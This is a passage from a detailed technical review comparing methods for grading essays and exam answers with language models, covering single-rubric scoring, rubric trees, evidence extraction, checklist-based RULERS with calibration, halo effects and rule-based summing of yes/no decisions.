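RAND's summary credits the single rubric with cutting error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction is relative to weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight grader Prometheus, which also used a single rubric. The figure therefore measures the benefit of a better model, not an advantage over the more complex methods. The tables above contain the evidence about methods, but Dev and colleagues report no significance tests that compare the methods directly.

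Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of nonexperts, using the single rubric for both. On the essays, GPT-4.1's normalized error was 0.03 lower than that of three administrative assistants. On BioTAQ, it was 0.015 lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about 19 cents. Based on these results, they recommend the single rubric as the default for open-ended tasks.

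### Why the trees may have done worse

The essay tree that Dev and colleagues print in an appendix has four subcriteria: structure and coherence (weighted 0.49), critical thinking (0.28), use of evidence (0.15), and language and mechanics (0.08). (They describe the tree as having six, so the printed one may not be exactly the one they ran.) The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average. Suppose an essay deserves a 5 on everything except language, where an accumulation of errors brings it down to a 3. Its total is 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 3 = 4.8. Under the official rubric, an accumulation of errors can be enough for a 3 overall. A rater might settle on 3, 4 or 5 after reading the essay, but the tree would give 4.8 to every essay with those four scores.

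HarmBench's rubric has conditions that can decide the whole score. A harmful reply that doesn't carry out the request doesn't count, and neither does a reply without code if the request was for code. A weighted average could give such a reply credit for the conditions it does meet. That might explain why the tree did so much worse on HarmBench than on the essays, but the report doesn't include the HarmBench tree, so this is only a guess.

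The essay tree's evidence subcriterion also mistakenly refers, at every level, to evidence "from source texts". The official rubric has no such requirement, and the human nonexperts were told that no external source was necessary. An essay with excellent examples from the student's own life could therefore get the lowest mark for evidence. The researchers reviewed the trees by hand and decided no changes were needed.

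Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned weights fitted the synthetic essays too closely. With the kind of tree they chose, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones. The figures were 0.109 and 0.167 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.110 and 0.180 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests weights on samples not used to choose them. This protects against fitting the quirks of particular samples, but not against a whole set that differs from real student writing. The synthetic essays were probably also easier to grade, because the filter removed every essay that the two models scored differently.

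The optimized DSPy prompt for the essays also tells the grader to score from 1 to 4, although the scale runs to 6. With four of the five models, DSPy's error on the essays was between 0.20 and 0.33. Some of the complex methods' poor results therefore come from how RAND's pipeline implemented them.

### What this means for a separate extraction stage

None of the five methods first records evidence and then scores from the record. The results count most directly against replacing an overall judgement with a weighted sum of partial ones, which AutoSCORE doesn't do because its scorer still chooses one overall score. The list of items comes closer to a two-stage grader, since it produces a yes/no flag for each element and a fixed rule adds them up, but it doesn't collect quotations. RAND's results give a reason to demand evidence that an extra stage helps before adding one to a grader that uses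 a capable model. They don't show that extraction would fail, and RAND didn't test a single call that writes out the evidence before the score.

The content of the intermediate step may matter more than whether there is one. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared several ways of checking an answer against a reference text, all in one call. In one, the model listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference. In another, it used a holistic rubric that included completeness as a criterion. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, the holistic design was more accurate with all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Half of the test answers gave only part of what the reference contained. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of these as partial when it listed their claims, because each claim was correct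 and the list didn't show what was missing.

A third design did much better than either. The model listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 72% with the holistic rubric to 93%. Zhang had made the partial answers by leaving out half of the reference's content, which is the fault this design checks for, so the gain probably won't be as large in ordinary marking. Still, the result suggests that an evidence record should have a field for everything the rubric requires, as AutoSCORE's does. An extractor that only collects good passages could make an incomplete answer look complete.

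RAND left out reasoning models because they were expensive and slow, and their results were hard to reproduce. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide more recent evidence on splitting criteria in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade nine sets of essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. Each model first judged one criterion per call, then judged the whole rubric in a single call, giving a verdict for each criterion.

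Judging the whole rubric together rather than in separate parts clearly changed accuracy in only 4 of the 27 comparisons. On the ELLIPSE essays, it raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to general questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on chatbot replies. Only the two essay gains remained significant at the 5% level after the main correction for the number of comparisons. Those gains may partly reflect less severe marking, since Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones when it judged traits separately and 1.05 below when it judged them together. Despite its overall gain on the essays, Luna's accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

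Separate calls cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much and usually brought no clear gain in accuracy. The models returned a verdict for each criterion in both conditions, so Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test a single overall score.

### The halo effect

The main objection to judging criteria together is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone's work influences the ratings of its separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. A marker who enjoys a fluent essay may credit it with better evidence than it contains. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that sends each criterion in a separate call by default, to reduce this risk.

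There is good evidence that other criteria in the prompt can change a verdict. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), models judged criteria one at a time and then up to ten together. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gave the same verdict both times on 89% of the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Because each conversation had several criteria, all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Chance variation explains little of this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same call. A larger model wasn't always steadier, since on scientific questions the 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts matched on 72% of criteria and the 8-billion-parameter version's on 77%.

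These figures measure consistency. The researchers treated the separate verdicts as the standard, but a verdict that changes when a model sees the full rubric may be better than the original. The order of the criteria or distraction could also change verdicts without any halo effect.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo effect more directly, using Brazilian students' practice essays for the national school-leaving exam, which has separate scores for five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the competency's difficulty. If a grader that scores one competency higher than predicted tends to do the same on the others, the differences between actual and predicted scores are correlated. Sunkavalli used the average correlation as the measure of halo.

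Six inexpensive models gave more independent scores to 125 essays when each of the five competencies had a separate call than when one call covered all five. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study's main hypotheses and describes it as exploratory. It does not show that separate calls brought the scores closer to human scores. The models also had to reply within 100 tokens, which left no room to set out reasoning before scoring.

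Human raters may be no less prone to the halo effect than language models. When Sunkavalli compared models with trained raters on two ASAP essay prompts, no model had a stronger halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. On the first prompt, the models' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the models and the people, suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

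If a halo effect influences human scores, agreement with those scores can't show whether a grader is free of it. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, asked language models for a single holistic score for learners' writing. In some cases, this score correlated more strongly with human scores for a particular aspect than the models' own scores for that aspect did. Learners who are strong in one aspect may usually be strong in the others, or the human raters' overall impressions may have influenced all their marks. Either way, a grader can agree closely with human scores without distinguishing a student's grammar from their vocabulary. That matters little if a school reports only a total, but it could mislead a student who wants to know what to work on.

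Extracting evidence first doesn't remove the halo effect by itself. AutoSCORE's extractor fills in every field in one call, so a strong conclusion could make it more likely to count a vague suggestion as an improvement. Even if the scorer sees only the record and not the student's prose, fluent writing can still affect the score by influencing the record.

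## The case for computing the final score by fixed rules

A third view is that a language model should never choose the score. It should answer narrow questions, such as whether a student applied the right formula, and a program should turn its decisions into a score. A person can check most of these decisions against the student's answer, and the same decisions always produce the same score. ETS's *c-rater* worked this way, but someone had to write model sentences for every concept. A language model can instead work from a description of each criterion. The designer still has to choose the rule that combines the decisions, which can be simple addition or a formula fitted to answers that people have scored.

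### Adding up yes/no decisions

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used a program to grade a Belgian entrance exam in mathematics for engineering students. For each question, the program sends the model a picture of the student's handwritten answer and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. In a single reply, the model explains to the examiner which criteria the answer meets, writes feedback for the student and marks each criterion true or false. The program then computes the score by adding up the points for the criteria marked true.

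One question, worth 8 points, asks for all real solutions of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. Schaus and Ronval show how the program graded a sample answer that a language model had written.

| Criterion | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the double-angle formula and substitute | 2 | true |
| Factorize the equation | 2 | true |
| Solve the first case, sin(2x) = 0 | 1.5 | true |
| Solve the second case, 3cos²(2x) − 1 = 0 | 2 | false |
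| State the full set of solutions | 0.5 | true |

In the second case, the answer gives only the positive square root and so misses some solutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model from 2026, noticed the missing root, and the program awarded 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 6 points. The rule can't give partial credit within a criterion, so an examiner who thinks the student deserves 1 point for the second case would have to split that criterion in two.

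The researchers graded 1,752 copies from the June 2026 exam, which examiners had already marked. The table compares Gemini's totals with theirs.

| Subject | Copies | Maximum score | Average error | Error as share of scale | Correlation | Same pass/fail result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 435 | 40 | 1.89 | 4.7% | 0.97 | 92.0% |
| Analysis | 437 | 50 | 2.78 | 5.6% | 0.94 | 89.0% |
| Algebra | 438 | 20 | 1.19 | 6.0% | 0.94 | 88.6% |
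| Trigonometry | 442 | 20 | 1.42 | 7.1% | 0.92 | 85.3% |

Some of the differences were the examiners' mistakes. In a few cases, an examiner had given full marks to a blank response by clicking "100% correct answer" instead of the neighbouring "question not answered".

Schaus and Ronval also graded the geometry exam four times with the same model. Any two runs agreed on 98.4% of the individual decisions, and a student's total differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. The addition never varies, so these differences all came from the model's decisions. They changed the pass/fail result for 23 of the 435 students, most of them close to the pass mark.

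A fixed rule does not correct a lenient model. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, had average errors of 6.0% to 12.8% of the scale. On the analysis exam, it gave students an average of 4.85 points too many because it tended to accept steps that resembled the right formula but contained subtle errors.

Schaus and Ronval didn't ask either model for a direct score, so their results show that this method can work well but not that it beats single-pass scoring. The exam also suited the method, because the examiners had worked from points-based rubrics and their totals were also sums. The researchers had a language model make those rubrics more explicit, turned penalties into positive criteria, and tested the wording on up to five copies per question.

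Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, compared direct scoring with scoring by formula on students' proofs by mathematical induction. GPT-4o either gave each proof a score from 0 to 100 or decided whether it met each of seven rubric items, which a formula weighted equally to compute the score. Both prompts included five similar proofs that people had graded. The formula's scores were significantly more accurate on two of the four questions, where root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily, fell from 16.3 to 14.9 points and from 17.6 to 13.7. There was no clear difference on the other two. The prompt for direct scoring didn't contain the rubric, however, so the gains could have come from the rubric instead of the formula.

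### How RULERS turns a rubric into small decisions

Adding up points is easy when the rubric lists them, but a holistic essay rubric describes each level in a paragraph. The grader RULERS converts such a rubric into a checklist before fitting a formula to human-scored answers. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced RULERS in January, and their revised paper adds a fourth dataset and new controls.

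A model converts the rubric into a checklist once, before any grading. For the ASAP 2.0 essays, it divides the holistic rubric into four traits: claim and position, evidence and elaboration, organization and coherence, and language conventions. It then writes 20 checklist items, such as whether the essay "states a clear position" in response to the prompt. The program locks the checklist by storing it with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits the text. Every essay is then graded on the same 20 items, whereas a single-pass grader has to interpret the official rubric again for each essay.

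Locking keeps the checklist consistent, but the checklist can still be wrong. Hong and colleagues ran the conversion three times with GPT-4o, and only one of the 60 items it wrote for ASAP 2.0 had no basis in the official rubric. Any fault in a locked item affects every essay, however, and the researchers acknowledge that locking can preserve a poor interpretation of the rubric.

To grade an essay, the program first numbers its sentences and paragraphs. The model then scores each checklist item 0 if the feature is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. It also supplies evidence in one of four forms, depending on the item.

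| Evidence type | Typical criteria | What the model supplies | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | A claim, an example, a spelling error | Words from one sentence | The words appear in the cited sentence |
| Span-level | Development of an argument, order of ideas | A passage from a paragraph | The passage appears in the cited paragraph |
| Global diagnostic | Tone, overall flow | A short comment with supporting passages | The passages appear where cited |
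| Weakly groundable | Qualities that a short quote can't justify | A decision with lower confidence or a request for human review | No match required; the item adds to the uncertainty |

Hong and colleagues required the models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, to copy quotes exactly, errors included. They show part of the output for a sixth grader's essay that encourages readers to join a volunteer programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. For the item on grammar, spelling and mechanics, the model quoted "oppurtunity of a lifetime" and gave the essay a 1. The program then checked whether those words appeared in the cited sentence.

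This check catches quotes that the model invented or attributed to the wrong sentence. In the January version, a trait without enough valid quotes couldn't get a high score. But the check only compares strings of characters, so it can reject a genuine quote because of a formatting difference. It also can't show whether a quote supports the decision, let alone was the real reason for it.

RULERS separates the model's judgement of the essay from the calculation of the score, but it too has no separate extractor. The model returns its decisions and quotes in the same reply, and in the sample output each decision comes before its quote, so the quote can't have influenced the decision. Schaus and Ronval's format instead has the model write its explanation before the true/false decisions.

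### From decisions to a score

The program first calculates a score for each trait. Let μ be the average of the trait's checklist decisions divided by 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let S be the top of the scale. The trait score is

s = 1 + (S − 1) × μ,

rounded to the nearest whole number and kept between 1 and S.

Suppose the trait for evidence has five items and an essay gets 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1.2, so μ is 0.6. On a scale of 1 to 6, the trait score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. An essay with 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 also gets a 4, even if one of the zeros is for never explaining how its evidence supports its position. The formula weights every item equally, and strengths can make up for any weakness, as they can with a weighted average in RAND's trees.

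RULERS calibrates these trait scores using 200 human-scored essays before reporting a grade. It first uses ridge regression to fit a formula that predicts the human score from several inputs. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, so the formula is less likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. For the Seagoing Cowboys essay, the inputs were the four trait scores (4, 4, 3 and 3), the logarithm of the essay's length, a confidence of 0.85, an uncertainty of 0.15 and an indicator for ties.

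The second step matches the distribution of the predictions to the distribution of human scores. If z is an essay's prediction, the final score is

g(z) = F⁻¹_human(F_model(z)),

where F_model(z) is the share of predictions at or below z, and F⁻¹_human finds the human score at the same position. Suppose that human raters gave 5% of essays a 1, 30% a 2 and 40% a 3. Scores of 3 then cover the range from the 35th to the 75th percentile. An essay whose prediction is at the 60th percentile gets a 3, whatever the prediction itself was. This spreads out the scores of a model that puts nearly everything in the middle of the scale.

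The trait scores for the Seagoing Cowboys essay averaged 3.5, and calibration gave it a 4, the same as the human score. But calibration also uses essay length, so two essays of different lengths can now get different scores even if their checklist decisions are identical. To work out the score, a teacher would need the fitted formula as well as the checklist and the rubric.

### How much of the gain comes from calibration

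RULERS learns from 200 human scores, so a fair comparison must give direct scoring the same advantage. Hong and colleagues therefore calibrated its scores with the same two steps and number of examples. The table shows QWK with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
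| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG (texts generated from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration helped direct scoring on all four datasets, but RULERS still did better. Its QWK was higher by 0.166 and 0.184 on the two sets of essays, but by only 0.033 on the summaries and 0.053 on WebNLG, where the standard errors of the individual QWK figures were between 0.02 and 0.03. On the summaries, RULERS also needed more human scores to match calibrated direct scoring. With 50 examples, its QWK was 0.281, compared with 0.362.

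Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone doesn't explain RULERS' results, but they calibrated RULERS and direct scoring using different information. The regression for direct scoring used only the model's final score, while the one for RULERS also used the essay's length.

Essay length strongly predicts the human scores in ASAP 2.0. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 of these essays directly. The human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, while the median correlation for the models' scores was 0.42. The researchers then used 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between score levels and tested those boundaries on the rest. Length alone reached a QWK of 0.688. The average score from the three best models reached 0.621, and combining that average with length raised it to 0.758.

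These graders used no checklist and no quotes. In one example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, the formula raised it to a 4 because of its length, and the human score was 5. Rangel and Davalos used newer models and different test essays, so their 0.758 doesn't show that their method is better than RULERS. But adding length gained them 0.137, about four-fifths of RULERS' 0.166 lead over calibrated direct scoring on ASAP 2.0. Much of that lead could therefore come from length. Calibrating the direct score together with length would show how much, but Hong and colleagues didn't run that test.

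Length might also help explain why the choice of model made so little difference to RULERS' results. In the January version, its QWK on ASAP 2.0 ranged from 0.683 to 0.728 across four models, while direct scoring ranged from 0.155 to 0.499. Hong and colleagues attribute this consistency to the locked checklist. But an essay's length is the same whichever model grades it, so a formula that relied on length would also give steady results. This explanation applies only if the January version used length too, and the paper doesn't list it among the inputs.

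Another comparison suggests that a checklist and a formula aren't enough by themselves. CheckEval, an earlier method, has a model answer yes/no questions and uses the share of yes answers as the score. After the same calibration, it reached 0.546 on ASAP 2.0, almost the same as direct scoring. It did slightly better than direct scoring on the summaries and WebNLG and slightly worse on DREsS.

RULERS' own rule needed calibration even more. When Hong and colleagues removed that step in the January version, QWK on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.728 to 0.264, below the 0.458 that the revised paper reports for uncalibrated direct scoring. On the summaries, it fell less, from 0.337 to 0.281. Averaging the checklist decisions may rank essays reasonably well, but the resulting scores don't match how human raters use the scale.

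Requiring evidence helped much less. In the revised paper, removing the requirement lowered QWK on all four datasets; on ASAP 2.0, it fell from 0.708 to 0.683. That drop of 0.025 is about four times the standard error of RULERS' QWK there, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other three datasets, the standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.03, so a drop of that size could be due to chance. A school might still want the quotes because they let a teacher find the relevant sentence, but they are unlikely to make the scores much more accurate.

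A fitted formula also depends on the human scores it was fitted to. Hong and colleagues warn that a formula fitted to one kind of writing, rubric or scale may not work for another. Rangel and Davalos had some success with essays on new topics. They fitted their formula to six of the seven ASAP 2.0 prompts and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each prompt in turn. QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 for five of the seven, but all the prompts came from the same collection and used the same rubric. A formula that rewards length could also fail once students know that it does, because they could pad their essays to raise their scores.

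### Qualities that can't be quoted

Qualities that no single passage can show, such as a smooth progression of ideas, are a problem for RULERS too. Across the three conversions of the ASAP 2.0 rubric, an average of only 6 of the 20 items could rely on a quote from one sentence, while 7 needed a paragraph and 7 needed a comment on the whole essay.

The evidence types let the program handle these items, but some decisions are still harder to check than others. The model judged the progression of the Seagoing Cowboys essay to be "formulaic" and gave it a 1 for overall flow, citing the phrases "for a few different reasons" and "In conclusion, I strongly encourage you to join". The program can confirm that the student wrote both phrases, but a teacher would have to read the essay to judge whether its progression is formulaic.

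Missing features pose a similar problem. If an essay never answers an opposing argument, there is nothing to quote, and the teacher has to search the whole essay to check the score of 0. A checklist still needs items for features that may be missing, as Zhang's experiment with partial answers showed.

Narrow questions can require broad judgement in mathematics too. Schaus and Ronval had the model grade the geometry exam four times. For most criteria about an equation, a coordinate or a numerical value, it made the same decision in all four runs on more than 96% of copies. For two criteria on a written proof, the figures were 88.3% and 91.5%. Both required only a yes or no, but the model still had to judge whether the student's argument was sufficient.

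A program that reads only the decision can also miss a contradiction between the decision and the model's explanation. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) describe a case in which a chatbot's reply was supposed to fail a criterion if it asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, correctly explained that a reply asked such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. A person reading the explanation would see the mistake, but a rule that adds up true/false values would award the point.

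### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Supporters of checklists often point out that they make different models give more similar results. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Jr. had three models judge the replies of 16 chatbots. With holistic scores, the pair of judges that differed most put only 7 of the 16 chatbots in the same position. When the score was the share of yes/no criteria met, that rose to 14. After the researchers removed 35% of the criteria, including those that every chatbot passed, all three judges produced the same ranking. The researchers chose which criteria to remove using the same judges' verdicts on the same chatbots, so the perfect match might not hold for new judges or chatbots. The study also didn't compare the rankings with human judgements.

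Han and Kim tested whether greater agreement between models brings them closer to people. They used five models as judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges scored texts from three datasets that already had human ratings:

- SummEval has news summaries that experts rated on four qualities.
- HealthBench has medical conversations with physicians' verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion.
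- USR Topical-Chat has replies in conversations that people rated on six qualities.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller criteria, while HealthBench's own 34 criteria stayed unchanged. The five judges then applied all the criteria to a set of practice texts. The editor rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it edited an equal number of randomly chosen criteria from the rest, using the same instructions. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests to the judges.

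On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria made the judges agree with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.069 higher than with the original rubric (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) and 0.074 higher than with the random edits. The gain therefore came from choosing the contested criteria, not from editing in general. But agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, fell by 0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

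The other datasets showed no clear effect. Alpha fell by 0.012 on HealthBench and rose by 0.027 on USR. Both changes were smaller than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest meaningful change. Agreement with people also fell slightly on HealthBench and rose slightly on USR, but neither change was significant after correction for the number of tests. On all three datasets, the judges' scores were a little closer to people's after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though these differences could also be due to chance.

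A possible reason, according to Han and Kim, is that when a criterion has two readings, an editor can make all the judges adopt the same one, but it can't determine without human ratings which one the raters had in mind. They recommend using disagreement between models to find unclear criteria and then using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

Han and Kim had planned to transfer some criteria from the judges to simple programs that detect repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and word overlap with the source. But the editor matched none of the 75 criteria to a program, so the judges kept them all and the study didn't test scoring by code. The results therefore don't show that a fixed rule combines decisions badly, though they do count against treating agreement between models as proof of accuracy.

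Inconsistent human ratings can also be part of the problem. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had eight models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5, with and without checklists written by GPT-4o. The models chose the final rating themselves. Using a checklist only for replies that had received inconsistent ratings did not significantly improve agreement with experts. Yet many checklist items that correlated poorly with the experts' ratings closely matched criteria that people had written. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, so some sound items may have looked useless because the ratings were inconsistent.

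RULERS uses human scores, as Han and Kim recommend, but only to fit the formula after the model has made its decisions. The formula can give less weight to a trait that doesn't predict those scores, but it can't change how the model interpreted a checklist item, even if the raters interpreted it differently.

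## Which approach is more accurate, and what it costs

Much of RULERS' accuracy comes from a formula fitted to human scores, so its results can't show whether a separate extraction stage helps. But in the same paper, Hong and colleagues also ran AutoSCORE as one of the rival methods, which provides an independent test of two-stage grading on texts that Wang and colleagues hadn't used.

### AutoSCORE run again by other researchers

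Hong and colleagues tested four models on 7,421 student essays from ASAP 2.0, 1,979 essays from DREsS, 1,038 summaries from SummHF and 611 short texts from WebNLG. The models graded the texts with direct scoring and with AutoSCORE, both without calibration. The table gives QWK for direct scoring, then for AutoSCORE.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
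| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 → 0.465 | 0.443 → 0.391 | 0.197 → 0.355 | 0.480 → 0.459 |
| DREsS | 0.240 → 0.196 | 0.284 → 0.156 | 0.249 → 0.045 | 0.297 → 0.171 |
| SummHF | 0.328 → 0.066 | 0.167 → 0.336 | 0.121 → 0.042 | 0.426 → 0.042 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 → 0.570 | 0.500 → 0.406 | 0.415 → 0.381 | 0.645 → 0.637 |

AutoSCORE had a higher QWK in 4 of the 16 comparisons and a lower QWK in 12. On average, its QWK was 0.064 lower. Four of the differences, one in AutoSCORE's favor and three against it, could be due to chance because they are less than twice the combined standard error of the two figures. Without those four, AutoSCORE's QWK was higher in 3 comparisons and lower in 9.

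This contradicts some of Wang and colleagues' results. GPT-4o and both Llama models graded ASAP essays better with AutoSCORE, but only the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved on ASAP 2.0.

Hong and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since a weak AutoSCORE makes RULERS look better. But if they had been careless with rival methods in general, the others should have done badly too. They also tested multi-trait specialization (MTS), in which the model scores each trait of the rubric separately and a program combines the scores. MTS beat direct scoring in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and CheckEval, which is based on yes/no questions, did so in 9. So either component extraction suits these rubrics badly or the researchers had trouble reproducing AutoSCORE in particular.

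The templates are a likely source of trouble. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for four rubrics, none of which applies to the new datasets, so Hong and colleagues had to decide again what the extractor should record. That is easy when a rubric asks for a conclusion and two improvements. It is harder for DREsS, which scores content, organization and language, because it is unclear what a template should record about organization. AutoSCORE did worse than single-pass grading on DREsS with all four models, by 0.043 to 0.204. Its inventors might have written better templates, but a school that adopted the method would also have to write templates for its own rubrics.

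The figures for the summaries may contain an error. AutoSCORE's QWK is 0.0419 with both Llama models, although the two models differ widely when they score directly. The standard errors are also nearly the same (0.0235 and 0.0232), as one would expect if someone had analysed the same set of scores twice. MTS also has identical values for the two Llama models on the summaries, and RULERS has identical values for GPT-4o and the larger Llama on DREsS.

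Token counts (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) give another reason to doubt the results on the summaries. If both of AutoSCORE's calls include the rubric and the text, together they should use at least roughly twice as many tokens as a single call. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSCORE used 2.1 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct scoring on the other datasets, but only 1.4 times as many on the summaries. Perhaps one of the calls lacked the original text, which a model needs to judge whether a summary is accurate or complete. That would explain the QWK of 0.066, which is barely above chance. But the ratio may also be lower because direct scoring had a longer prompt on this dataset.

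Excluding the summaries, and the doubtful figures with them, reduces AutoSCORE's average deficit from 0.064 to 0.039, but it still loses 9 comparisons and wins 3.

### Ranking the answers or using the scale

A grader can have a low QWK because it ranks the answers badly or because it uses the scale differently from human raters, and calibration can correct much of the second problem. Hong and colleagues applied the same calibration to direct scoring, AutoSCORE and the other rival methods. The table gives QWK with GPT-4o-mini.

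| Dataset | Direct | AutoSCORE | Direct, calibrated | AutoSCORE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.541 | 0.470 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.196 | 0.345 | 0.244 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.066 | 0.366 | 0.066 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.570 | 0.561 | 0.565 |

Before calibration, AutoSCORE was slightly ahead of direct scoring on ASAP 2.0 and clearly ahead on WebNLG, but afterwards it was 0.071 behind on ASAP 2.0 and level on WebNLG. Its lead on WebNLG therefore seems to have come from marks that were closer to the human scale. A school with enough marked examples could get the same benefit by calibrating direct scores. MTS also lost its lead on both sets of essays after calibration. On the summaries, calibration made no difference to AutoSCORE, which suggests that its scores contained almost no information about quality.

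Better use of the scale can't fully explain the gains Wang and colleagues reported. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, also rose in 9 of their 12 comparisons.

### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effect of written evidence from that of a second call, and it also gave AutoSCORE more computation than the baseline. A language model does computation for every token it processes, so a model that writes a paragraph before the score does more than one that replies with a single digit. The extra text might help for that reason alone, even if it isn't evidence.

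Hong and colleagues write that their direct scorer "may include rationale". If it usually did, AutoSCORE was compared with a stronger baseline in their experiment than in the original one, which could partly explain why it did worse.

The experiment by Xiong and colleagues suggests that the kind of writing a model does before scoring affects its accuracy. Their ordinary step-by-step prompt told the model to assess a story's clarity, development, organization and language, in that order, before scoring it. Their evidence-centered prompts told it to give evidence that matched the rubric. The table gives QWK for the prompts without scored examples.

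| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, score requested directly | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Ordinary, step-by-step reasoning | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Evidence-centered | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Evidence-centered, step-by-step reasoning | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.671 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered QWK in every grade, with either kind of prompt, but asking for evidence raised it. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the gain was between 0.053 and 0.092, similar to GPT-4o's average gain of 0.065 from AutoSCORE in the paper that introduced it. These figures are a better guide to the effect of asking for evidence than the larger gains with scored examples, where the written analyses may also have helped. Even these figures are probably too high, because the prompts differed in other ways.

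Part of the improvement came from the model using the scale better. With the ordinary step-by-step prompt, the model gave about 59% of the stories a 2, while human raters gave 20% of them a 2. The evidence-centered prompt also ranked the stories a little better. Without examples, its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.025 to 0.039 higher than the ordinary prompt's.

These gains came from single calls, so a two-stage grader should have to beat a single call that identifies evidence first.

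Safilian, Beheshti and Elbourn (2025), in *RATAS*, report a much larger gain over direct scoring. Their program uses GPT-4o to split each row of a rubric into smaller rules until it can't simplify them further. The model then judges whether an answer meets each rule, and a formula combines the results into a score. They tested it on 417 answers, averaging 366 words, from university project courses, with rubrics that had 34 criteria in all. The mean absolute error was 0.031 with RATAS and 0.236 with direct scoring by GPT-4o, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. For answers longer than 600 words, the errors were 0.060 and 0.277.

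The GPT-4o baseline was less accurate than a grader that gave every answer the average mark would have been. Its R² was −0.63, and a negative value means that its squared errors were larger in total than those of the constant mark. Based on the published figures, the constant mark would have had a root-mean-square error of about 0.23, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a normalized error of only 0.119 when Dev and colleagues had it score essays in one call, although those were different texts with a simpler rubric.

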